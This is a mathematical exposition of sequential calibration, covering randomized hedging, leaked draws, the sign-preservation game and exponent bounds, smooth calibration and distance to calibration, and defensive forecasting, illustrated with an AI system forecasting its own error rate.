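Larger gaps leave a larger remainder, so the calibration error depends on how fast S can grow. For any two gaps, the balanced product, which is 1.2 in the example, is at most $\sqrt{S/8}$. The expected first-order change is therefore at most $\sqrt{S}/(\sqrt{2}\,N)$ per round, so in the long run S can grow no faster than about T²/(8N²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this keeps the expected average calibration error below about 0.12 when forecasts are multiples of 10% and 0.036 when they are whole percentages. The error shrinks like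 $1/\sqrt{N}$, the order that Foster and Hart give for this version.

Their final version does better by replacing each gap with an average error, the observed frequency minus the forecast. Suppose the learner in the example has forecast 40% thirty times and 50% ten times. It made 15 mistakes after the 40% forecasts, a frequency of 50%, and 3 after the 50% forecasts, a frequency of 30%. The average errors are +0.1 and −0.2, so it now forecasts 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Unused forecasts count as having zero error, so the learner begins by trying each grid value once.

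With this change, the expected average calibration error falls in the long run to at most 1/(2N), or 5 percentage points when forecasts are multiples of 10%. No forecaster restricted to that grid can guarantee less, because if each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the two closest forecasts, 0% and 10%, are both off by 5 points.

The procedure doesn't need to know in advance how long the game will last, but its proof gives a weaker bound for a fixed number of rounds than Hart's existence argument. For yes-or-no outcomes and multiples of 10%, the inequalities in Foster and Hart's proof yield

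$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{calerr}(T)}{T}\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{400} + \frac{11\left(1 + \ln (T/11)\right)}{T}}$$

This falls below 10% after about 12,000 rounds, compared with Hart's 1,000. The 12,000 is an upper limit from a simple proof, so the procedure may well need fewer.

Randomizing between neighbours was part of the theory almost from the start. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster (1999) presents a similar rule, which he says is almost identical to the first algorithm he and Vohra found in 1991. In his words, the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast". The theorem, by the statistician David Blackwell, covers repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers, and it gives conditions under which a player can drive the average list into a target region. Foster's list records how far each forecast's observed frequency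 is above or below where it should be, and the target is the region where all of these excesses are zero or less. Using the theorem shortened the proof to a few pages, and Carvajal (2009) simplified it further in *Statistical Calibration*.

### Why a leaked draw breaks the guarantee

The forecaster must hide the last digit until the adversary has chosen the outcome. In the example with gaps of +3 and −2, an adversary that sees the forecast will make the answer wrong if it is 40% and right if it is 50%. The first-order change in S is then +3.6 with probability 2/5 and +2.0 with probability 3/5, which averages 2.64 instead of 0.24.

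A finer grid brings the expected first-order change toward zero only if the forecaster's random draw stays hidden from the adversary. In that case, the expected change is 2.4 times the grid spacing. If the draw leaks, the adversary can add two terms that would otherwise cancel, so the expected change is 2.4 × (1 + the spacing), which approaches 2.4 as the grid gets finer.

Hart's proof fails at its first step if the adversary sees the draw, because the adversary then has new strategies, including Dawid's rule. Even a forecaster that knows the adversary is using this rule has no good reply, since the true probability isn't determined until the forecaster announces its forecast. Under this rule, the calibration error is at least T/2 for every possible series of draws, just as for a deterministic forecaster.

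Foster and Hart compare this to any two-player zero-sum game, where a randomized strategy that is optimal when the opponent doesn't know its outcome stops being optimal once the opponent does. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, they point out that leaks do not harm a deterministic forecaster judged by a smoothed test.

### What an AI system would need

The theorem assumes nothing about the questions, the learner's ability or the adversary's computing power. It does make demands on how the forecasts come about and what happens to them afterwards. An AI system that runs such a procedure on its error forecasts gets the guarantee only under these conditions:

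1. Its randomness is fresh. The adversary must not be able to predict a draw from earlier draws or from anything else it has. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed, so an examiner with a copy of the system and its seed can compute every forecast in advance. A copy without the seed reveals only the distribution, which the theorem allows.
2. The draw stays hidden until the outcome is settled. For an error forecast, this means that the question, the system's answer and the standard for grading it are all fixed before anything that could affect them depends on the draw. An examiner who runs the same question many times and enters only the most embarrassing runs in the record has, in effect, seen the draw. A language model that writes its error forecast first and its answer second can break the condition without any examiner, because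 the answer may then depend on the number it has just written.
3. It gets truthful feedback after every round. The procedure balances whatever results it receives. Each false report can shift the calibration error by at most 1, so if 5% of the reports are false, the true average calibration error may be up to 0.05 larger than the one the system sees.
4. There are many rounds, and the system keeps its counts throughout. For multiples of 10% it needs only 22 numbers, two for each forecast, but it must carry them from one conversation to the next. If users want calibration in each of 50 subjects separately, the system needs 50 such tables, and every subject needs its own thousands of rounds.

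Randomness alone doesn't make a forecaster calibrated. Many language models give different confidence figures when asked the same question twice, because they generate text partly at random, but nothing makes that randomness balance the model's past errors. A model that randomly gives a 20% or 30% chance of being wrong, when it is wrong half the time, is miscalibrated even if an adversary can't predict which figure it will give. The procedure works because it uses the record of past forecasts and outcomes to compute the right probabilities for its random choice, so it needs feedback.

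Even when all the conditions hold, the bounds above limit only the expected error. If the expected average error is 10%, a single run can still end above 20%, though with probability at most one half. This matters less in the long run, because Foster and Hart also prove a version of the guarantee that holds with probability one.

### Backcasting

The procedure doesn't take the question into account. If the learner in the example has to add 2 and 2, under hedging it still announces a 40% or 50% chance of error, because that is where its record has gaps to balance. For this reason Foster and Hart think "forecasting" is a misnomer here and propose "backcasting". The forecaster chooses a forecast whose error will tend to have the opposite sign from its past errors, so that its record can hardly get worse on average, whatever happens next. It doesn't predict the next outcome, which would be impossible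 against an unrestricted adversary.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes a family of algorithms, named after a strategy of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, that derive each prediction by correcting past mistakes and need no knowledge of the future. In 2011, Foster and Vohra contrasted calibration with merging, a stronger property. Calibration guarantees that forecasts will eventually be consistent, in hindsight, with what happened, while forecasts that merge with the truth will also be consistent with what happens afterwards.

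Foster and Hart aren't surprised that calibration is common among real forecasters, since it is so easy to achieve for yes-or-no events. Their examples include the election and sports site FiveThirtyEight. By June 2019 it had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart think it would be interesting to check whether forecasters' current errors tend to offset past ones, though they don't suggest that forecasters hedge deliberately. A good calibration record is weak evidence of knowledge, because an ignorant forecaster can produce one too.

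The forecasts are still useful to people who act on them. Suppose checking an answer costs 30 cents and letting a mistake through costs a dollar. Someone who trusts the forecasts will check every answer whose forecast chance of error is above 30%. If 35% of the answers given a 20% chance of error are wrong, leaving them unchecked costs 35 cents each on average, 5 cents more than checking. This difference is the user's regret, the amount the best single policy for those answers would have saved in hindsight.

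Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that if the forecasts are calibrated, regret of this kind goes to zero for every user with bounded losses. The proof uses proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating its true probability. Every decision problem of this sort defines such a rule, and the user's average regret equals the calibration part of the score under that rule. This regret is at most a constant times the average calibration error, so the same calibrated procedure works for all these users.

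The comparison covers only policies that depend on the error forecast. A user who can see that the question was 2 + 2 will do better by ignoring a hedged 40% forecast of error and skipping the check.

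## How many rounds the randomized guarantee needs

The randomized guarantee concerns the long run, which a real system may never reach. If a company will withdraw a system after its 500th mistake, and the system gets 5% of its answers wrong, it has 10,000 rounds. If its total calibration error grows like $T^{2/3}$, the classical rate, its average calibration error by then is about 4.6 percentage points. This is hardly better than no guarantee, because a learner that always gave itself a 0% chance of error would be off by only 5 points. If the total grew like $\sqrt{T}$, the average would be 1 point.

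If the total error after $T$ rounds is of order $T^a$, the average error is of order $T^{a-1}$, so it takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/(1-a)}$ rounds to bring the average down to $\varepsilon$. That is about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds for $a = 2/3$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for $a = 1/2$. The best possible exponent $a$ for yes-or-no outcomes is unknown, but it lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288.

### Honest forecasts are not the best ones

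The simplest lower bound comes from letting a fair coin decide whether each of $T$ answers is wrong. A forecaster that always says 50% is then off by the difference between the number of mistakes and $T/2$. This difference averages about $0.4\sqrt{T}$, or 400 in a million rounds, and no forecaster can make its error grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

The classical upper bound comes from Hart's forecaster, which rounds the true probability to a grid. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe a source on which this rule incurs an error of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the source has 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, with a 1% chance of a mistake in each round of the first block, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster that reports these true probabilities uses 100 different numbers, so the rounds fall into 100 groups. Chance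 shifts the number of mistakes in each group by about 31 on average, and since the gaps can't cancel across groups, the total error is about 3,100. A forecaster that says 50.5% throughout has only one group, so most of the shifts cancel and its error is about 330.

A forecaster can also cover up old errors. If it has seen too few mistakes after forecasts of 50%, and the next answers are certain to be wrong, it can keep forecasting 50% until half of those answers are mistakes. An adversary has to prevent both tricks to force more than $\sqrt{T}$ calibration error.

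Qiao and Valiant handle the single big group by having the adversary stop early. After the first quarter of the million rounds, the forecaster that always says 50.5% has predicted about 94,000 more mistakes than occurred. The adversary can then make every remaining answer right, so the shortfall in any group with too few mistakes never shrinks. If other groups have too many mistakes, the adversary preserves either the total shortfall or the total excess, whichever is larger, and this is at least half the error.

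The adversary changes the chance of a mistake to stop the forecaster from cancelling out its earlier calibration errors. If the forecaster has seen too many mistakes at 50%, the adversary moves the chance to 75%, where further forecasts of 50% would only increase the surplus. If it has seen too few, the adversary moves the chance to 25%. From 75%, the next move is to 62.5% or 87.5%, and so on. Each move halves the remaining range, so after about 20 moves in a million rounds, the available probabilities are so close together that one forecast will do for all of them. The adversary therefore has to reuse parts of the range, which lets the forecaster cancel out some errors. Qiao and Valiant invented a game to work out how many errors can remain.

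### The sign-preservation game

The game has a row of numbered cells, all empty at the start, and two players, now usually called the pointer and the labeler. Each round goes as follows:

1. The pointer picks an empty cell or ends the game.
2. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in that cell.
3. Every minus to the left of the cell and every plus to its right disappears. Their cells stay closed for the rest of the game.

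The pointer wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end, and the labeler wants as few as possible. A plus remains if all later moves are to its right, and a minus remains if they are all to its left.

With seven cells and three rounds, the pointer can keep every sign by using binary search. It picks the middle cell first, then goes right after a plus and left after a minus, each time picking the middle of the remaining cells.

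| Round | Pointer's cell | Labeler's sign | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | plus | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | 6 | minus | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | 5 | plus | · · · + + − · |

The pointer should stop here. Moving it to cell 7 would add the minus in cell 6, for no net gain, and moving it to any of cells 1 to 3 would lose both pluses.

This strategy keeps only 8 signs on 255 cells, but the pointer can nest it. The pointer divides a row of 255 × 255 cells into 255 blocks and plays the eight-round strategy on the blocks. Each time it picks a block, it plays a complete eight-round game inside, and the majority sign there counts as the block's sign. At least four signs survive in each of the first seven blocks and all eight survive in the last, so at least 36 signs remain after 64 rounds. The dictionary search alone would keep 15 on a row of this length. Each further level multiplies the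 rounds by 8 and the surviving signs by at least 4.5.

### From surviving signs to surviving errors

The adversary turns a pointer's strategy into a sequence of outcomes by dividing the T rounds into epochs, one for each move in the game. Each cell stands for a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and when the pointer picks a cell, answers are wrong with that probability for the whole epoch. The forecaster unknowingly plays the labeler, because its forecasts determine the sign the adversary enters. The sign is a plus if the rounds with forecasts near that probability had more mistakes than predicted, and a minus if they had fewer.

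The rule for removing signs describes when the forecaster can cancel an earlier error. Suppose an epoch at 50% leaves 30 more mistakes than predicted. If a later epoch uses 45%, the forecaster can predict 50% again and shrink the surplus by an average of 0.05 per round. A move to the left therefore erases a plus. If all later epochs use higher probabilities, the forecaster cannot reduce the surplus this way.

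Within an epoch, the forecaster can stay close to the true probability, in which case luck alone produces an error of about the square root of the epoch's length. Or it can stray outside the cell. Each such forecast then adds a small expected error, and the adversary stops early once these errors have accumulated. If the pointer can keep $k^\beta$ signs on $k$ cells in $k^\alpha$ rounds, the best choice of $k$ gives a calibration error of order $T^c$, up to a logarithmic factor, with

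$$c = \frac{2\beta + 1}{\alpha + 2\beta + 2}$$

This exponent is above 1/2 whenever the number of surviving signs grows faster than the square root of the number of moves. Nesting meets this condition because 4.5 is more than √8 ≈ 2.8. It gives an exponent of 0.528, which was the first improvement on coin tosses.

### Reusing cells breaks the 2/3 barrier

Dagan and colleagues changed the rules so that a cell becomes available again once its sign is erased, and the labeler may choose which of the removable signs to erase. The changed game also gives upper bounds on the forecaster's error, because a labeler strategy that leaves few signs yields a forecaster with low error. If the pointer could keep a fixed fraction of the signs on n cells in n rounds, $T^{2/3}$ would be optimal up to logarithmic factors. But they proved that the labeler can limit the number of remaining signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$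 for some positive ε, so some forecaster has an error of at most order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

Their forecaster knows the true probability, as in Hart's proof, but doesn't always announce it. Suppose the true chance of a mistake is 43%. If mistakes have been too frequent in past rounds where the forecaster announced 60%, it announces 60% again, because this shrinks the surplus on average. If it has no old calibration error to reduce, it announces a number slightly below or above 43%, depending on the labeler's strategy. This deliberately creates a small calibration error in a direction that later rounds are likely to let it cancel.

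The labeler's strategy splits the board into halves. When a move in the right half erases many minuses in the left half, the labeler favours minuses for a while because there is now room for them, so fewer pluses accumulate. The labeler repeats this recursively within each half, and the small reductions together lower the exponent.

Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$ with an oblivious adversary, one that does not react to the forecaster. This confirmed Qiao and Valiant's conjecture that such an adversary can do better than tossing coins.

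The proof of the new upper bound, like Hart's, relies on the minimax theorem and doesn't give a forecaster that anyone could run in practice. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zihan Zhang replaced the true probability with an estimate and added a correction, based on Blackwell's theorem, that stops the differences between estimates and outcomes from accumulating. The resulting forecaster has an exponent below 2/3 and runs in polynomial time, but that time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. For a million rounds that is about 2 × 10²² steps, ignoring constants, which would take about 230 days on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second. Foster and Hart's hedging procedure, by comparison, needs only a small table.

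Neither result gave a number for the exponent. Dai and Fishelson obtained 0.662942288 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. They simplified the labeler's strategy from four phases to two, which left few enough conditions for a computer to search for good parameters. The search found no improvement before the ninth decimal place, so a much lower exponent probably requires a different strategy or a sharper analysis. Their proof again uses the minimax theorem.

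### What the exponents mean for a million rounds

The table converts the exponents into average errors, with every constant set to 1 and logarithmic factors left out.

| Bound | Exponent | Average error after a million rounds | Rounds for an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| Lower, cells used once | 0.528 | 0.15% | 17,000 |
| Lower, cells reused | 0.54389 | 0.18% | 24,000 |
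| Upper, October 2026 | 0.662942288 | 0.95% | 860,000 |
| Upper, classical | 0.6667 | 1.00% | 1,000,000 |

Only the first and last rows are reliable at this length, because their constants are about 0.4 and 1. The constants in the other proofs are extreme. With the constants in their proof, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound exceeds the coin-toss bound only after more than 10²⁰⁰ rounds. Dai and Fishelson's bound on the number of surviving signs has a constant of about 2 × 10²⁰. A board with n cells can never hold more than n signs, and for a game of n rounds their bound is below n only when n is above roughly 10⁵⁹⁰.

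Such constants often come from loose steps in a proof, so the forecasters may do much better. But a lower exponent doesn't show that one forecaster beats another over a million rounds. Even with equal constants, the latest exponent would reduce the classical error by only 5%.

The improvement also depends on a test that lets forecasters cover up their errors. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) considers forecasters that must also be calibrated within certain groups of rounds. With just three groups, the lower bound rises to $T^{2/3}$. Forecasts far from the true probability now show up as errors in one of the groups, while honest forecasts accumulate chance errors, as in the example of the 100 blocks. Ji and Gu proved that the optimal rate is $\sqrt{T}$ if the test instead smoothly pools nearby forecasts.

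### Saying which kind of mistake it was

A learner might have to forecast what kind of mistake it will make, such as an arithmetic slip, a false fact or a misread question. Its forecast is then a list of probabilities that add up to 100%, one for each category, including "right". Computing the calibration error means grouping the rounds with identical lists and adding up the gaps over all categories.

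The number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of categories. If probabilities are multiples of 10%, there are 11 lists for two categories, 1,001 for five and about 20 million for twenty. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) states that Foster and Vohra's method needs $(1/\varepsilon)^{\Omega(d)}$ rounds for d categories, which is exponential in d. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found a method that needs only polynomially many rounds in d for any fixed accuracy. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number from roughly $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. For 100 categories and an average error of 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this reduces the number of rounds from 10²⁰⁰ to 10²⁰. Foster and Vohra's method would need about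 10¹⁰⁰, so at this accuracy Peng's bound improves on it only when there are many more categories.

After each round, Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weight 1 for the latest, 1/3 for the one before, then 1/5, and so on. It draws its next forecast from the stored averages, with probabilities proportional to the same weights. Suppose a learner makes an arithmetic slip and then gives two right answers. The stored averages for the chance of a slip are 100%, 25% and 13%, and the learner announces them with probabilities 13%, 22% and 65%, respectively. The main theorem's rates apply to the score of the announced distribution over forecasts, and they also hold in expectation for forecasts drawn from it.

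Peng proved that any forecaster needs at least about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, so a number polynomial in both d and 1/ε is not enough. The exponent of d therefore lies between log(1/ε) and 1/ε, up to constants and smaller factors. For ε = 1%, these limits are about 5 and 100.

Computation is a separate obstacle. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, studied a smoothed form of calibration and showed that an algorithm achieving it in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε could also find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method finds them in general. Foster and Hart point out that this hardness applies to procedures that have to find a fixed point. Procedures based on minimax only have to solve problems that take time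 polynomial in their size, although on a grid that size grows exponentially with d.

If the forecaster must also be calibrated within groups, the number of rounds needed depends heavily on how many independent dimensions the true probabilities can vary along. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when there are s such dimensions, the total calibration error over T rounds has a lower bound of order $T^{(s+1)/(s+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of categories. If the probabilities of all kinds of mistake vary together along one line, the exponent is again 2/3. With ten dimensions it is 11/12, so halving the average error at that rate takes 4,096 times as many rounds.

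A learner with a limited number of rounds can aim for a weaker guarantee. It could make a separate yes-or-no forecast for each kind of mistake, each with the guarantee for two categories. But the probabilities might not add up to 100%, and separate calibration doesn't cover decisions that depend on several forecasts at once, such as whether to check the arithmetic or the facts. Another option is U-calibration, which requires only that every user with a bounded proper scoring rule does nearly as well as with the best single forecast repeated in every round. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* shows that the optimal total error over T rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for K categories. With 100 categories, reaching an average error of 10% then takes about 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. However, a learner can meet this standard without telling its risky answers from its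 safe ones.

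## Deterministic forecasters judged by a smoothed test

Dawid's adversary works because the ordinary calibration error puts forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% in separate groups, just as it does 10% and 90%. If the score is chosen so that small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly, the impossibility result no longer holds, and a deterministic forecaster can keep its average error small against any adversary, including one that sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

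Qiao and Zheng (2024) show in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that tiny changes to the forecasts can greatly change the ordinary calibration error. Suppose a learner gets 500 of 1,000 answers wrong and forecasts a 50% chance of error for every answer, so that its calibration error is 0. If it raises the first forecast by 0.000001 percentage points, the second by 0.000002, and so on, no two forecasts are equal. Each round then forms its own group, with a gap of about one half between forecast and outcome, and the calibration error rises to about 500.

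### Two scores without jumps

Smooth calibration replaces the groups with weights. A checker picks a function $f$ that gives every forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, multiplies each round's difference between outcome and forecast by that weight, and adds up the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest total that any permitted function produces:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(T) = \sup_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

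The checker may use only functions whose slope never exceeds 1, so the weights it gives to forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% differ by at most 0.002. It can still examine forecasts around 20% by choosing a function with a bump there, but a bump that is zero outside 10% to 30% can be at most 0.1 high.

Distance to calibration is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would have made them perfectly calibrated:

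$$\mathrm{CalDist}(T) = \min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|$$

Here $q$ ranges over all sequences of forecasts that have a calibration error of exactly 0 on the same outcomes. The 1,000 perturbed forecasts have a distance of at most 0.005, because moving them back to 50% brings their calibration error to 0. Qiao and Zheng adapted this distance from work on fixed distributions, and proved that it is at least half the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error plus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$.

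A learner that uses Laplace's rule of succession against Dawid's adversary does well on both scores but badly on ordinary calibration error, which is about 502 after 1,000 rounds. Half of its forecasts are exactly 50%, and the others are just below. Since half of its answers are wrong, raising the lower forecasts to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, and the changes add up to only about 1.5.

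Laplace's rule still fails against other adversaries, so a guarantee on all sequences requires a better rule. If the learner gets the first 500 answers wrong and the next 500 right, its error forecasts in the second half fall only slowly, from nearly 100% to 50%. Overall, it predicts about 340 more mistakes than it makes, so its smooth calibration error is at least 340.

### Almost one step ahead

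Qiao and Zheng proved that some forecaster keeps its expected distance to calibration to at most order $\sqrt{T}$, but their method requires solving an extremely large game. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) then gave a deterministic algorithm, Almost-One-Step-Ahead, that a person could run by hand.

The algorithm keeps the books of an imaginary forecaster who cheats. Forecasts lie on a grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. In each round the cheater names two neighbouring grid values, waits for the outcome, and then claims to have forecast whichever value was closer to it. For each grid value, the algorithm records the cheater's gap, the number of actual mistakes minus the number predicted. A round goes as follows:

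1. The algorithm finds two neighbouring grid values where the cheater's gap is zero or positive at the lower value and zero or negative at the upper one.
2. It announces either of them. In the example below it always announces the lower one.
3. After the outcome, it credits the cheater with the upper value if the answer was wrong and the lower value if it was right, and updates that gap.

A suitable pair always exists, for the same reason as in forecast hedging.

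The table shows the algorithm against Dawid's adversary, with forecasts in multiples of 10%. The algorithm keeps its current pair as long as that pair is suitable. Otherwise, it moves up after a mistake and down after a right answer until it reaches a suitable pair.

| Round | Pair | Announced forecast | Adversary's choice | Cheater's forecast | Cheater's gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 50% | 40% | wrong | 50% | +0.5 |
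| 2 | 50%, 60% | 50% | right | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 50%, 60% | 50% | right | 50% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 40%, 50% | 40% | wrong | 50% | 0 |

From round 5 on, the pattern repeats. The ordinary score is bad, as it must be for a deterministic forecaster. Every answer with a 40% forecast is wrong and every answer with a 50% forecast is right, so the calibration error after four rounds is 2.2. The cheater forecast 50% all four times and two of the answers were wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated. The announced forecasts differ from the cheater's by 10 points in two of the four rounds, so their distance to calibration is at most 0.2.

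The proof of the general bound has three steps. First, the cheater's gaps always stay between −1 and 1. The cheater claims an upper value only after a mistake, when the gap at that value was zero or negative, and the mistake raises the gap by at most 1. It claims a lower value only after a right answer, when the gap at that value was zero or positive, and the right answer lowers the gap by at most 1. There are m + 1 grid values, so the cheater's calibration error is at most m + 1.

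Second, the distance to calibration never exceeds the ordinary calibration error. If we replace each forecast with the share of wrong answers in its group, the result is perfectly calibrated, and the changes in each group add up to that group's gap. So some perfectly calibrated sequence lies within m + 1 of the cheater's forecasts.

Third, the announced forecast and the cheater's forecast belong to the same pair, so they differ by at most 1/m per round and T/m in total. Adding the two distances and choosing $m = \sqrt{T}$ gives

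$$\mathrm{CalDist}(T) \le \frac{T}{m} + m + 1 = 2\sqrt{T} + 1$$

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just in expectation. For 40,000 rounds, the grid has steps of half a percentage point and the bound is 401, an average distance of about 1% per round. The ordinary score is a harder test, and at the classical rate it takes about a million rounds to reach the same average.

### Why a leak does no harm

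A deterministic forecast is in effect always leaked, since the adversary can compute it before the outcome is settled. The proof above still holds, because it covers every possible outcome in every round.

Foster and Hart give a more general argument, based on fixed points. In the hedging example, with gaps of +3 at 40% and −2 at 50%, the forecaster drew one of the two values at random. Foster and Hart instead let a forecast between two grid values count partly towards each. A forecast of 46% counts 2/5 towards 40% and 3/5 towards 50%. With these weights the two gaps cancel, so the forecaster announces 46% without randomizing.

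If the adversary sees the 46% and makes the answer wrong, the gap at 40% grows from 3 to about 3.22, but the gap at 50% shrinks from −2 to about −1.68. The sum of the squared gaps rises from 13 to 13.15, or to 13.11 if the answer is right. By contrast, a leaked random draw raised the sum by more than 2.6 on average.

A fixed point exists because the weighted gap changes continuously with the forecast. The gap is positive if there have been too many mistakes near that forecast and negative if there have been too few, so it is either zero somewhere or has the same sign everywhere. If it is zero somewhere, the forecaster announces that value. If it is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 100%, which the outcome can't exceed, and if it is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0%, which the outcome can't fall below. In every case, the first-order change in the sum of squares is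 zero or negative for both outcomes. The sum therefore grows by at most 1 per round, and no gap can exceed $\sqrt{T}$ after T rounds. For more than two kinds of outcome, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this argument.

Foster and Hart call a forecaster continuously calibrated if its average error goes to zero for every way of dividing forecasts among bins with continuous weights. A single deterministic procedure achieves this for all such divisions. Continuous calibration implies smooth calibration, and ordinary calibration implies both.

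Randomly rounding the deterministic forecast reproduces the randomized forecaster. For example, rounding 46% to 40% with probability 2/5 and to 50% with probability 3/5 gives the same draw as before. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* proves that forecasts rounded this way pass the ordinary test up to an error that depends on the grid, as long as the rounding stays hidden until the outcome is settled.

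### Order √T is the best possible

Fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of order $\sqrt{T}$, but Qiao and Zheng showed that they don't force the smoothed scores to be that large. If a forecaster has seen 30 more mistakes than it predicted, it can forecast 51% for a while instead of 50%, which shrinks the surplus by 0.01 per round on average. The ordinary score would put these forecasts in a new group, but a smoothed score counts them almost as forecasts of 50%. With such corrections, the expected distance grows no faster than $(\log T)^{3/2}$.

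Qiao and Zheng's own adversary, which tosses coins and stops at a favourable moment, forces only an error of order $T^{1/3}$. Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026 with an adversary that makes corrections expensive. They developed part of the proof with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Let S be the number of mistakes so far minus the number predicted. The adversary has two phases:

1. While S is between $-\sqrt{T}/3$ and $\sqrt{T}/3$, it makes the next answer wrong with probability $q = \tfrac12 + \lambda S$, where $\lambda = 3/(4\sqrt{T})$. This probability stays between 1/4 and 3/4.
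2. Once S reaches either limit, it freezes. It makes all remaining answers wrong if S is positive and right if S is negative.

After the freeze, S can't shrink, because every forecast is between 0% and 100%. A checker that weights every round equally then finds an error of at least $\sqrt{T}/3$.

A forecaster can avoid the freeze only by correcting its surplus of mistakes. In a game of a million rounds, a surplus of 100 raises the chance of the next mistake to 57.5%. To shrink the surplus by 0.02 per round, the forecaster must announce 59.5%. The checker can detect this with the weights $f(p) = \tfrac12 - p$, which give a positive score when too few mistakes follow high forecasts. The correction adds 0.095 × 0.02 = 0.0019 per round to the checker's score. With a fair coin, the forecaster would make the same correction by announcing 52%, which would add only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

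The proof compares two expected changes in each round before the freeze, where $p$ is the forecast:

$$\text{change in } S^2 = q(1-q) + (q-p)^2 + 2S(q-p)$$

$$\text{score under } f = (q-p)^2 - \lambda S(q-p)$$

Correcting a surplus makes $S(q-p)$ negative, which lowers the first line and raises the second. Adding $\lambda/2$ times the first line to the second cancels these terms and leaves at least $\lambda q(1-q)/2$, or $9/(128\sqrt{T})$, whatever the forecaster does. Over $T$ rounds without a freeze, the total is at least $9\sqrt{T}/128$. This total includes $\lambda S^2/2$, which isn't a score. But that term is at most $|S|/2$, and the checker can score that much by shifting its weights up or down by one half.

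So either the surplus reaches the limit or the checker's score keeps growing. Ji and Gu combine the two cases to show that every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$, with half that bound for the distance. For a million rounds, the distance is at least 29, while Almost-One-Step-Ahead guarantees at most 2,001. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is therefore settled, but the constant could still fall considerably.

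Randomized forecasters face the same lower bound, even when the sequence of outcomes is fixed in advance. The adversary can construct that sequence by simulating the game against the forecaster's average forecasts. Forecasters need randomness hidden from the adversary under the ordinary score, but under the smoothed test it can improve on Almost-One-Step-Ahead by at most a constant factor.

### A sceptic who bets continuously

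*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) reaches the same idea through gambling. It adds a third player, a sceptic, who bets against the forecasts. For error forecasts, imagine a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is wrong and whose price is set by the forecast, so it costs 40 cents when the forecast is 40%. The sceptic can buy or sell any number of tickets, and the forecasts were bad if the sceptic gets rich without ever risking debt.

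In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) describe a sceptic who sees each forecast before betting and an adversary who follows Dawid's rule. The sceptic buys tickets when the forecast is below 50% and sells them otherwise. With bets of the right size, the sceptic's money doubles every round, so one dollar becomes 1,024 dollars after ten rounds. Vovk and Shafer trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

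In defensive forecasting, before the forecaster announces a probability, the sceptic has to state how many tickets it will buy at each possible price, and the number must change continuously with the price. Suppose it will buy 3 tickets at 40 cents and sell 2 at 50 cents, with the number changing steadily in between. At 46 cents it neither buys nor sells, so the forecaster announces 46%. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 100%, because a ticket that costs a dollar can't make a profit. If it would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0%. The sceptic's money therefore never grows, whatever the outcomes.

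How good the forecasts are depends on the bets they defend against. If the sceptic checks only the total number of mistakes, the forecaster ends up repeating the last outcome, forecasting a 100% chance of a mistake after each mistake and 0% after each right answer. The predicted total is then off by at most 1, but the forecasts are useless. To enforce calibration, the sceptic has to bet on a mistake when similar forecasts have been followed by mistakes more often than forecast, and against one when they have been followed by mistakes less often.

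Vovk and colleagues tried a forecaster of this kind on 1,000 random outcomes, each a 1 with probability one half, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random part, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again when the ones began, pausing around 50% on the way.

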